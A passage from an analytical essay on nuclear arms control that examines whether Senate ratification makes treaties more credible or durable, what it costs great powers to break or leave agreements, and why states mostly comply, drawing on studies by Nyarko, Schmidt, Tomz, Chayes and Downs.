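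A rival also learns more from ratification about the president who sought it than about the next one. Senate votes have been a poor guide to whether the United States stays in a treaty, even though a two-thirds majority usually requires support from both parties and senators often remain in office longer than presidents. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and Republican presidents withdrew from both. New START passed by only 71 to 26, and the United States stayed in it to the end.

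### Do treaties last longer?

Contrary to what Martin's theory suggests, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway (2008) argued that congressional-executive agreements are more reliable than treaties, and that this is one reason the United States should almost abandon the treaty procedure. Both houses have already voted for these agreements as law, and Congress can write limits on withdrawal into the statute. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, asks why anyone uses treaties when a close substitute is easier to produce.

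In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) tested whether treaties and executive agreements are interchangeable. Nyarko recorded when each agreement disappeared from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of American agreements, and applied survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the chance that an agreement will end in a given year if it has lasted until then, and it can include agreements still in force.

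Nyarko found that treaties were more likely to survive than comparable congressional-executive agreements, even after allowing for other influences on durability, such as which president made the agreement. Even a small difference in yearly risk adds up. If one group loses 1 per cent of its remaining agreements each year and another loses 2 per cent, about 74 per cent of the first group and 55 per cent of the second will be left after 30 years.

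The finding counts against Hathaway's claim, but it does not show that Senate approval makes an agreement last. In a reply to the study, Koremenos (2019) points out that survival on the list is a proxy for durability. An agreement may drop off because it has achieved its purpose or because a better one has replaced it, and neither is a failure of commitment. An agreement can also stay on the list while a party violates it, as the INF Treaty did for years.

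Selection is the larger difficulty, because presidents are more likely to choose the treaty form when they expect an agreement to last, and the Senate keeps out some agreements with weak support. Statistical controls can account for who was president, but not for how serious each government was about a particular deal, because nobody can measure that directly.

This kind of selection is consistent with Martin's theory, since a signal works only if serious governments choose it more often than others do. Foreign partners might reasonably trust a treaty more than an executive agreement even if ratification had no effect of its own. But in that case a president could not make a shaky promise more reliable by sending it to the Senate. The study is also only an indirect guide to arms control, because a typical agreement on its list does not require a great power to give up weapons.

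### One test ban, three legislatures

The United States, Russia and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the same day in September 1996, and it reached the approval procedures of all three. The US Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the required two-thirds. Only 7 per cent of the Republicans who voted supported it. According to Bower (2008), the vote was widely considered the worst foreign-policy defeat of Bill Clinton's presidency.

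In Russia, both houses of parliament must pass a law to ratify a treaty of this kind, and the president then signs it. Withdrawing requires another law. Parliament approved the test ban in 2000, when it could still obstruct a president. It had delayed START II for seven years, most of them under Boris Yeltsin, who wanted the treaty approved.

By 2023 Russia's parliament no longer resisted in this way. In February, the day after Putin announced that Russia would suspend New START, it passed a law suspending the treaty and left him to decide when to resume. In October he suggested that Russia could revoke its ratification of the test ban to match the American position. Both houses approved the revocation with no votes against, and he signed the law on 2 November, within a month of raising the idea.

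In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or abrogate important treaties. It has fewer than 200 members and meets about every two months. The Communist Party controls the committee, so its votes mostly confirm what the leadership has decided. Chinese officials have said for more than 20 years that the nuclear test ban treaty is before the legislature, which has not approved it.

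By Martin's reasoning, approval from a legislature that the leader controls adds little credibility, because it is equally easy for a sincere leader and an insincere one to get. That control also makes it easy to leave the treaty. A rival must therefore judge Putin's or Xi's intentions mostly from other evidence, such as their forces or the inspections they accept. A promise may be steadier under one long-serving leader than under American presidents who change with elections, but only until that leader changes his mind.

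Yet China evidently thinks that ratification matters. It has not ratified the test-ban treaty, although doing so could have improved its image years ago. This suggests that it does not want the full legal obligation while the United States remains free of it. A vote by a controlled legislature proves little, but it can still create that obligation and turn it into orders for officials.

As far as the public evidence shows, ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not make Russia behave differently from the United States and China. Russia's ratification stood for 23 years, while the other two only signed. None of the three has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1996, though Washington has accused both Russia and China of secret tests. The missing ratifications have had a clearer effect on verification, because the treaty's on-site inspections still cannot begin, even though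 the Arms Control Association counts 188 signatories.

### What doves pay for votes

How much a president must concede to win Senate approval also depends on whether the president is a hawk or a dove. In American politics, a *hawk* is willing to spend heavily on defence to gain an advantage over rivals, and a *dove* would rather spend less. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* that doves can get arms treaties through the Senate but have to make more concessions than hawks do.

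In their model, a politician's payoff from the country's military effort is

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

where m is the share of national resources that goes to the military, f is the rival's share, and g measures hawkishness. The first part is what remains for other uses, and the second is the value of the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for.

In an invented example, the United States spends 20 per cent of its resources on the military and its rival spends 10 per cent. A treaty would cut these shares to 16 and 5 per cent. If the rival cheats, it stays at 10 per cent.

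| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.4) | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Senator whose vote decides (g = 0.9) | 1.40 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Hawk (g = 1.6) | 1.87 | 2.06 | 1.82 |

A hawkish president, a dovish president and the deciding senator all gain from the treaty if the rival complies. The dove also gains if the rival cheats, because the dove wants to cut spending anyway. The senator knows less than the president about whether the rival can be trusted, and can't learn this from a dove's signature, since a dove would sign either way. A hawk would sign only if the deal looked safe, so the senator can rely on the hawk's judgement.

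A dovish president can close this gap with the endorsement of a senator who knows the subject and is tough on defence. That senator can demand something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues show that the endorsement can reassure other senators even if they know the president made concessions to get it. A hawkish expert would demand much more to endorse a dangerous treaty, so a moderate demand suggests that the treaty is safe.

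In 1972 Nixon agreed to the military's requests for a new submarine and a new bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" both anyway. In 1979 Carter needed Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues trusted on defence, to support SALT II. Nunn and two colleagues asked for military spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Carter had planned 3 per cent, resisted for months, and then offered about 4.

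The second pair came after the Cold War. The Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty. Barack Obama's New START was similar in many ways, but Obama first offered $80 billion, then promised $85 billion over ten years, to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator the White House had courted most, still opposed the treaty, but Obama won Bob Corker's endorsement and 13 Republican votes.

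Four treaties are too few to prove the theory, and they differed in more than who was president. Relations with Russia were much better in 2002 than in 2010, after Russia's war with Georgia. New START also had a new inspection system for senators to examine. The model gives the most leverage to an endorser who is more hawkish than the deciding senator, but Nunn was slightly more dovish by the measure of ideology that Kreps and colleagues use. They also concede that hawkish objections are hard to tell apart from a wish to deny the other party's president a success.

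The argument complicates the idea that ratification signals restraint. Obama made larger concessions than Bush to win ratification, which by Martin's reasoning should have made the commitment more believable. But much of what he conceded was investment in nuclear weapons, which would not normally reassure a rival. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the extra spending in either 1979 or 2010. Kreps and colleagues also expect growing hostility between Republicans and Democrats to increase the concessions Democrats must make, pushing them towards agreements that avoid the Senate.

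### Promises outside the Senate

The record of arms control gives only loose support to the idea that legal form determines how long a promise lasts.

| Agreement | Form | How long the United States kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Ratified treaty | Almost 30 years, then withdrew |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Congressional-executive agreement | Full five-year term |
| SALT II | Signed but never ratified | About seven years, then abandoned |
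| INF Treaty | Ratified treaty | 31 years, then withdrew |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Political commitments | Largely kept since 1991 |
| New START | Ratified treaty | Full 15 years, though it withheld data from 2023 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | Less than three years, then abandoned |

SALT II came close to ratification. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it 9 to 6 in November 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month, and Carter gave up on a full Senate vote. Dan Caldwell, a historian of the ratification debate, believes the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in August 1979.

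Ronald Reagan attacked SALT II as a candidate, but as president he said in 1982 that the United States would not undercut existing strategic agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he chose to dismantle an older missile submarine to make room for a new one under one of the treaty's limits. He abandoned the limits in 1986, citing Soviet violations. Even if the Senate had approved the treaty, it would have expired at the end of 1985.

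Neither side needed a legal duty to keep observing SALT II, since satellites could monitor most of what it limited and each side could match a build-up by the other. But SALT II was an unusually detailed political commitment, because years of treaty negotiations had produced exact limits and counting rules. Each side therefore knew what restraint required.

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were even less formal. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

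The main advantage of these promises was speed, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Washington worried about who would control thousands of small, scattered weapons. START I had taken nine years to negotiate and did not enter into force until December 1994. But the promises did not let either side inspect the other, and they probably lasted because they suited both countries' armed forces.

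The 2015 Iran deal had the opposite combination, with close verification but weak support in Washington. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The Obama administration treated the deal as a political commitment. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

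President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. Because the deal was a non-binding political commitment, Trump could leave without giving notice or getting approval from Congress. Mulligan explains that a president who can make such a commitment alone can also end it alone.

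A treaty with Iran probably would not have survived either. Trump left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved almost unanimously, little more than a year after he left the Iran deal. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution against the deal, and 34 could have blocked a treaty, so Obama probably had to choose between a political commitment and no agreement. The same opposition that ruled out ratification also led to the withdrawal, so the deal's short life is weak evidence that its legal form caused it to fail.

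### What a pledge could not replace

An agreement's legal form matters most when the agreement needs inspectors. START I expired on 5 December 2009, before the United States and Russia had finished negotiating New START. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) recalls that the White House proposed to fill the gap with a short political pledge not to build beyond the old limits. Russia refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors.

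The refusal was plausibly more than a legal excuse. Inspectors at another country's missile bases need immunity from arrest and access to military secrets, and the officials who admit them need assurance that doing so is legal. A president's statement may not provide any of this. A pledge would have kept the limits in place without the on-site inspections needed to check them. The two presidents instead promised to keep cooperating "in the spirit of" the expired treaty, and inspections did not resume until 2011.

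Lewis proposes a three-way pledge that would avoid the problem by relying on satellites. Where satellites are good enough, as they mostly were for SALT II, a political commitment can achieve much of what a treaty would, and it can start at once. A ratified treaty is worth the extra trouble when the limits are too detailed or the weapons too easy to hide for remote monitoring. It can also give a rival a few months' notice of withdrawal and some evidence of how much support the promise has at home.

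Ratification does not give a government a reason to stay in an agreement that no longer suits it. The US Senate and both houses of the Russian parliament had approved New START, which gave American inspectors a clear legal right to visit Russian bases. When Russia refused to let them return in 2022, Washington could cite that right to call the refusal a violation, but the inspectors still did not get in.

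## What does it cost a great power to break or leave an agreement?

Russia openly kept American inspectors out in 2022, so the United States easily detected the violation. The difficulty was deciding how to respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé had raised this problem in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". He argued that a state thinking of cheating has to consider what will happen after it gets caught. If it expects to evade the response or easily tolerate it, even excellent inspections will not deter it.

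Breaking or leaving an agreement could hurt a great power in four ways. Its rival may stop holding back, other countries may impose sanctions, governments may become less willing to make deals with it, and its leaders may lose support at home. The evidence on all four is patchy, and much of it comes from situations very unlike a dispute between nuclear rivals.

### From evidence to response

A violator faces few consequences until someone proves the violation, persuades others and decides to act. Iklé wrote that the evidence had to strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) found that many American allies had come to distrust American evidence. The yellow rain charge had done lasting damage, and Washington later failed to convince critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was making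 weapons. Allies may also prefer to dispute the evidence, since accepting it would mean joining in the punishment.

A government may have its own reasons not to respond when another breaks a treaty. Iklé expected it to worry that a response would endanger other policies that seemed more important. Britain and the United States had this worry when they kept quiet about the Soviet biological weapons programme to protect Gorbachev. The United States also took about a year to go public about Russia's 9M729 missile after raising it with Moscow, and another five years to leave the INF Treaty.

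Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short", and thought sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He therefore put more weight on military responses. He distinguished measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement from measures that go further. If the injured state only restores the balance, he argued, the violator can tell itself "heads you lose, tails we're even", because at worst it ends up where it would have been without the agreement.

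Suppose an undetected violation is worth 2 to the violator, and detection only returns both sides to where they would have been without a treaty, which is worth 0. Even with a 90 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.2 on average. If detection also brings a loss of 1, cheating is worth −0.7. Iklé concluded that the injured state must be ready for a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms race.

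This calculation compares cheating with having no treaty at all. Restoring the balance penalizes a state that gains from the treaty, because that state would lose those gains too, but it does not penalize a state that already wants to leave.

### Losing the other side's restraint

American pressure worked over the Krasnoyarsk radar partly because Gorbachev wanted a new strategic arms treaty. Russia already wanted to be rid of the INF Treaty, which helps explain why pressure failed over the 9M729 missile.

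A threat to retaliate in kind is also empty if the victim does not want the banned weapon. Roberts points out that the United States was not going to answer Russian violations of the Biological Weapons Convention by rebuilding its own arsenal.

When a state leaves a treaty openly, the loss may take years to appear. Dodge notes that the American exit from the ABM Treaty led to the Moscow Treaty's cuts, not to the Russian build-up that supporters of the ABM Treaty had predicted. That is fair for 2002, but Russia could hardly afford a build-up then, and Putin blamed the American exit for the new weapons he presented in 2018.

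Roberts found few cases in which other states had restored a violator's compliance without regime change. Even fewer cases involve great powers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. Only the radar case involved a nuclear superpower, and Germany and Iraq had accepted their limits after losing a war.

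### Sanctions

In 2018 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the INF Treaty and impose new economic sanctions on Russia. A Carnegie Endowment commentary called this combination unprecedented in the history of disarmament. Governments have more often used sanctions against smaller states. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions played an important part in getting the decisions Washington wanted. North Korea nevertheless later left the NPT and built nuclear weapons.

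The results look weaker against great powers. American sanctions on Chinese missile companies in the 1990s led to promises that Beijing only partly kept. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Western governments expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats and the United States imposed sanctions. Two years later, someone poisoned Alexei Navalny with a similar nerve agent. If Russia was responsible for both attacks, the penalties for the first did not deter the second.

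Sanctions also lose force when a government has already used them for something else. Since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the United States has cut off much of its trade with Russia, so it has less left to withhold if Russia breaks or leaves a treaty.

### Does leaving a treaty damage a state's reputation?

The best evidence on reputation comes from treaties in general. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) covers 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, with 74,255 ratifications and only 572 unilateral withdrawals. Because one withdrawal often prompts others, Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

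The outcome is how many of the departing state's existing treaties other countries join each year. Because all countries may sign fewer treaties in some periods, Schmidt used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change among members of the abandoned treaty with the change among similar countries outside it. In a simplified example, members go from joining 1.5 treaties each to joining 0.5, a fall of 1, and non-members go from 1 to 0.5, a fall of 0.5. The design attributes only the difference between the two falls, 0.5, to the exit.

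In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with it, relative to non-members. Schmidt calculates that, for a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, this reduces ratifications over those seven years from 368 to 339. The effect was 5.3 per cent one year after the exit, peaked at 9.8 per cent after four years, and was still present after ten.

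Non-members did not react, although withdrawals are public. This fits poorly with the usual idea of reputation, in which everyone who learns that a state is unreliable should become more careful. Schmidt argues that withdrawal instead damages the state's relations with the other members of the treaty. The main results show no drop in joining before the announcement, which counts against the possibility that exits merely reflect relations that had already worsened.

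In 1966, for example, France left a NATO agreement on forces that allies stationed in one another's countries. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still sought tougher terms from France in later talks. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until Charles de Gaulle's death in 1970, and had returned to the earlier rate by 1972. This recovery may be unusual, since in the wider data the effect of leaving a treaty is about the same whether or not the departing state changes leaders.

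The effect was larger when a major power left, so strength does not seem to protect a state from it. But only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and Schmidt excluded two-party treaties because the records often do not show which side ended them. The data therefore omit the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and they end before the American withdrawals from the INF and Open Skies treaties. Schmidt also counted agreements without measuring their importance, so a country that joined 8 per cent fewer treaties with the United States could still have signed the most important one.

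The political scientist Daryl Press argues in *Calculating Credibility* that leaders in a crisis mostly ignore an opponent's past behaviour. They judge its threats by whether it has the power to carry them out and enough at stake to do so. Press studied the crises before the Second World War and those over Berlin and Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly let his own deadlines over Berlin pass, but Western leaders went on taking his threats seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. A promise of restraint may work differently from a threat, because a rival depends on the promise for years and cannot always see whether the other side is keeping it.

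The history of New START fits Press's argument better than it fits a strong theory of reputation. In February 2021 Russia agreed to extend the treaty by five years, less than three months after the United States left Open Skies and 18 months after it left the INF Treaty. Washington agreed too, although it believed that Russia had cheated on the INF Treaty for years. Each side still wanted limits on the other's long-range forces and, unlike a country that distrusts a trading partner, could not look for them elsewhere.

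Reputation can still affect the terms of an agreement. A state that has seen its partner cheat may demand more inspection, and one that has seen its partner withdraw may avoid cuts that would take years to reverse. George Downs and Michael Jones suggest that a state can also have different reputations on different subjects, so governments might trust it on trade but doubt it on missiles. Neither effect would show up clearly in a count of ratifications.

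### Do voters punish leaders who break their word?

An *audience cost* is the political damage leaders suffer at home for going back on a public commitment. Most of the research concerns military threats. If voters punish a president for backing down, foreign governments have more reason to believe the president's threats. A promise to limit weapons could be more believable for the same reason.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that leaders lose public approval when they make a threat and don't carry it out, using experiments in surveys of the American public. In the main experiment, just over 1,100 participants read about a country invading its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to send troops but never did. The United States did not fight in either version, but disapproval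 was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty grew as the president escalated further before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active people.

A treaty limit is a promise not to do something, so breaking one is more like entering a conflict after promising to stay out than like backing down from a threat. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy and colleagues tested how Americans react when a president breaks such a promise. The president lost support, though less than for backing down from a threat.

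People may also care more about the policy than about the promise. In *Promises or policies?*, Chaudoin told some participants that their leader's trade policy broke an international agreement. Participants with no opinion on trade responded clearly to the broken agreement, but those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little. If arms control works the same way, a president whose supporters dislike a treaty risks little of their support by leaving it.

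There seems to be no published experiment that randomly varies whether a president breaks or leaves an arms-control treaty. The nearest evidence is a University of Maryland survey on US withdrawal from the INF Treaty. About two-thirds of respondents wanted to stay in the treaty, including 77 per cent of Democrats, and CISSM reports that even a slight majority of Trump voters agreed after considering a strongly worded argument about Russian cheating. The survey sampled 1,131 registered voters, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, according to Defense Daily's *Two Thirds Oppose US Withdrawal from Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty*. In related polling, a majority opposed breaking the nuclear-testing moratorium, even if a test might make possible a better weapon for destroying an enemy's arsenal.

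The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that Republicans and Democrats were divided over leaving the INF Treaty, although about nine in ten in each party wanted some agreement with Russia to limit nuclear weapons. The Maryland respondents may have been less partisan because the survey made them consider the arguments before answering. Most voters never do that, and a president can supply the arguments for them.

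Government criticism of a treaty can reduce public support for it. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and Nuclear Ban Treaty* tested such criticism in an experiment with 1,219 Americans, using a treaty banning nuclear weapons that the United States has refused to join. Criticism on security grounds was among the most effective ways of turning people against the treaty. Withdrawing from an agreement can have a similar effect. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, concludes that announcing a withdrawal works mainly as a cue to the leader's supporters, and that American exits are most likely to weaken Republicans' support for particular forms of cooperation. If so, a president's own supporters may move towards his position instead of punishing him for leaving.

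A survey cannot show whether people would remember a broken treaty when they voted. In February 2026, the week New START expired, NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* reported that 91 per cent of Americans and 89 per cent of Trump voters favoured capping American and Russian arsenals. Such support means that a new treaty would be popular, but not that a president would lose an election without one.

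### Autocrats and the diplomatic record

Putin and Xi do not face competitive elections, but other people could in principle punish them. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that an autocrat can face audience costs if members of the ruling group can see that he has backed down and are able to remove him. Weeks found that in military disputes, the threats of most autocracies were about as credible as those of democracies. Personal dictatorships were among the exceptions, because insiders there cannot easily act together against the leader. On this reasoning, the Soviet Politburo that removed Khrushchev in 1964 was a more serious check than anything Putin faces now. Xi has probably weakened the check in China too by removing rivals and term limits.

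Jessica Chen Weiss has shown how the Chinese public can matter without elections. The government allowed anti-American protests after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. Nationalist protests can turn against the government, so taking the risk of allowing them can show that Beijing will not easily compromise. Stopping them can signal that it wants to compromise. Protests therefore help China make a threat believable, but they do much less for a promise of restraint, because the protesters want the government to be tougher.

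Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in actual crises found few. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard concluded in 2011 that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about the policy than about whether it matches what leaders said earlier. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs decided their outcomes.

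These findings weaken the claim that rivals rely on one another's audience costs, but they do not refute the survey experiments. A leader who expects to be punished for breaking a promise may avoid making it or may keep it, and either way the historical record will contain few punishments. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes research that points to a further problem. The research found that people judge leaders more on whether they seem competent than on whether they have protected the country's reputation. A president who appears to have a good reason for leaving a treaty might therefore face very little punishment.

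### Why the strongest states often pay less

The institutions that could impose a penalty depend on the states they would have to punish. The great powers can veto sanctions in the Security Council. *Strong States' Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* explains that the International Court of Justice can hear cases against the United States, Russia or China only where they have accepted its jurisdiction. They can withdraw that consent. In October 2018, the United States announced it would leave a protocol that let the court decide disputes over diplomatic relations.

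Countries that punish a great power also lose trade or take on military risk themselves, while every member of the treaty shares the benefit, so each would rather let someone else do it. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members little interest in Iraq's. Europeans might likewise care a great deal about a Russian missile that could reach Berlin and much less about a Chinese one aimed at Guam.

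When a powerful state leaves, the others often try to get it back. Von Borzyskowski and a co-author studied withdrawals from 532 international organisations since 1909 and found that organisations tended to survive the exit of an economically powerful member, often because they reformed or the member returned. In later work, Schmidt finds that exits speed up reform of the treaty a state leaves but hinder reform elsewhere. So a great power can lose goodwill, as Schmidt's first study suggests, and still get some of the changes it wanted.

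Withdrawal statistics alone cannot show how much a state loses by leaving a treaty. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* counts more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, and finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. Perhaps they lose more by leaving security agreements, but they may also choose them more carefully, or stay in them and cheat secretly, which withdrawal records would not show. Some of the states that leave most often, such as Canada and Sweden, are also among those most committed to international cooperation, so frequent withdrawal is a poor measure of bad faith.

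### Keeping a treaty the other side is breaking

The victim of a violation can weaken the punishment too, sometimes for good reasons. Real violations are often partial, and the victim may be better off keeping the rest of the treaty than ending cooperation for good (a "grim trigger") and facing a permanent arms race.

Suppose a treaty is worth 10 a year to a state, and a rival's violation reduces this to 8. If the victim left, it would punish the rival but lose the remaining 8. A victim that considered only its own yearly gains would stay even if the damage were almost five times as large. It may still leave earlier to discourage worse cheating, but it would give up the treaty's remaining benefits by doing so.

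A state that leaves a treaty often loses useful information, even if it doubts the other side's compliance. Egel and Vaynman (2021) note in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that Open Skies flights helped the United States respond to Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, although Washington had doubted Russian compliance with the treaty since at least 2010. Governments can also show treaty data to allies without revealing their own intelligence sources. A state that leaves may not get a better agreement, since a replacement could take years to negotiate and might fail in the Senate.

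In the foreword to Dodge's study, Keith Payne argues that American officials value the arms-control process so much that they avoid confronting violations and keep observing agreements long after their opponents have stopped. A US defence secretary similarly complained that the commission that handled disputes under the SALT and ABM agreements was "a diplomatic carpet" for hiding Soviet violations.

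The criticism applies to the long silence over Soviet biological weapons, but a state can stay in a treaty and still object to violations. The United States publicly accused Moscow of violating the ABM Treaty by building the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it stayed in the treaty and signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. If the United States had left the ABM Treaty at once, the radar would no longer have been a violation.

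Egel and Vaynman recommend writing penalties into agreements, so that the victim of a violation can respond without leaving. The Iran nuclear deal had such a penalty, called *snapback*. If a participant complained that Iran was not complying, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, seven years after the United States abandoned the deal, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A similar clause against a great power would be harder to write. Washington, Moscow and Beijing would each have to give up the veto that protects them, and the others would still have to enforce the sanctions.

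## Do arms-control treaties change what states do?

Great powers usually stay within the arms limits they sign, even though other countries can do little to punish them for exceeding those limits. Treaties might hold them to limits they would otherwise exceed, or they might sign only treaties whose limits they would have stayed within anyway, which researchers call a *selection effect*. If selection explains all of the compliance, states could comply perfectly without the treaties changing what they do.

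### Why states mostly comply

In their 1993 article "On Compliance", the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally tend to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, so they seldom want to break them. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it as a matter of routine because they have no time to reconsider every rule. Most also feel some duty to obey the law.

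When states did fall short, Chayes and Chayes blamed bad faith less often than ambiguous treaty text, a lack of money and staff to do what the government had promised, or social and economic conditions that changed faster than the state could adapt.

Some disputes between the great powers fit this account. Washington and Moscow argued for years over converted American launchers, partly because they read New START's rules on conversion differently. Both countries missed deadlines for destroying their chemical weapons, a huge industrial task, but eventually finished.

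Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this the "managerial" school, because it treats a lapse as a problem for the parties to solve together. Its remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, more transparency, and technical and financial help, such as American money for dismantling Soviet missiles. Chayes and Chayes distrusted sanctions, since only major powers can impose them alone, and warned that retaliating over a small violation could lose a state support it would need later. They also thought that transparency alone could deter cheating, because a state gains less from a violation that others will probably discover.

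That last point applies to violations that are useful only while they stay secret, but not to a state willing to break a limit openly, as Russia did when it turned away New START inspectors. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a harder case for the managerial school. The ban was clear and violating it took a great deal of extra work, so neither ambiguity nor lack of capacity can explain the violation.

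### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states mostly comply with treaties and that enforcement is rare, but they deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They argue that states may comply because they sign treaties that require little change in their behaviour. They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent has done any harm. She counts equally few mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler.

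States also choose which agreements to pursue, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect someone to break. Downs and colleagues therefore want to know a treaty's *depth*, meaning how much it requires states to change from what they would have done without it. Compliance with a shallow treaty is weak evidence that states would comply with a deep one.

In their model, deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut deeper than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on assumptions about trade, but the same reasoning applies to missiles if hiding some brings a larger advantage when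 the other side has fewer.

The arms agreements of the 1970s look shallow by this standard. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze launchers for land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. It also allowed both sides more submarine missiles. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 per cent by 1985. Total nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles it allowed on bombers, could have grown by 50 to 70 per cent.

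But how shallow a freeze looks depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a state has 1,500 missiles and has been adding 200 a year. A five-year freeze requires no cuts, so its depth is zero compared with the state's current forces, but 1,000 missiles compared with the trend. If the state had secretly planned to stop at 1,600, the true depth is 100. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are crude, and for most arms treaties the plans that would show the true depth are incomplete or still secret.

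The INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty and START I were much deeper, and none of them had formal penalties. START I cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. They compare crediting the treaties with the change in Soviet behaviour to crediting NATO with the difference between Germany's behaviour during and after the Second World War.

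This reply is stronger for START I than for the INF Treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, when the Soviet Union still controlled eastern Europe. Moscow finished destroying the missiles covered by the treaty six months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Gorbachev's aims had already changed by the time he signed, so the INF Treaty may still have reflected a new policy more than it caused one. But no arms treaty could count against the argument if its defenders treat every shallow treaty as support and attribute every deep one to a change in politics.

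Downs and colleagues also look at violations, which selection should distort less. They call the Washington naval treaty of 1922 the most ambitious arms-control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each about 20 per cent larger than announced, which is hard to blame on ambiguity or lack of capacity.

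Two of their other examples are weaker. The Japanese battleship *Yamato* was almost twice its announced weight, but Japan began building it in November 1937, after the treaty had lapsed. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, but the United States argued that another clause, on protecting existing warships against air and submarine attack, allowed the extra weight, which is the kind of ambiguity Chayes and Chayes had in mind.

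The managerial school therefore seems to describe most everyday lapses in compliance correctly. But Downs and colleagues are right that the good overall compliance record cannot show what would happen under much stricter limits. Their evidence that stricter limits need enforcement is thinner for arms control than for trade. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for international cooperation than dispute procedures and enforcement combined.

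### Separating effect from selection

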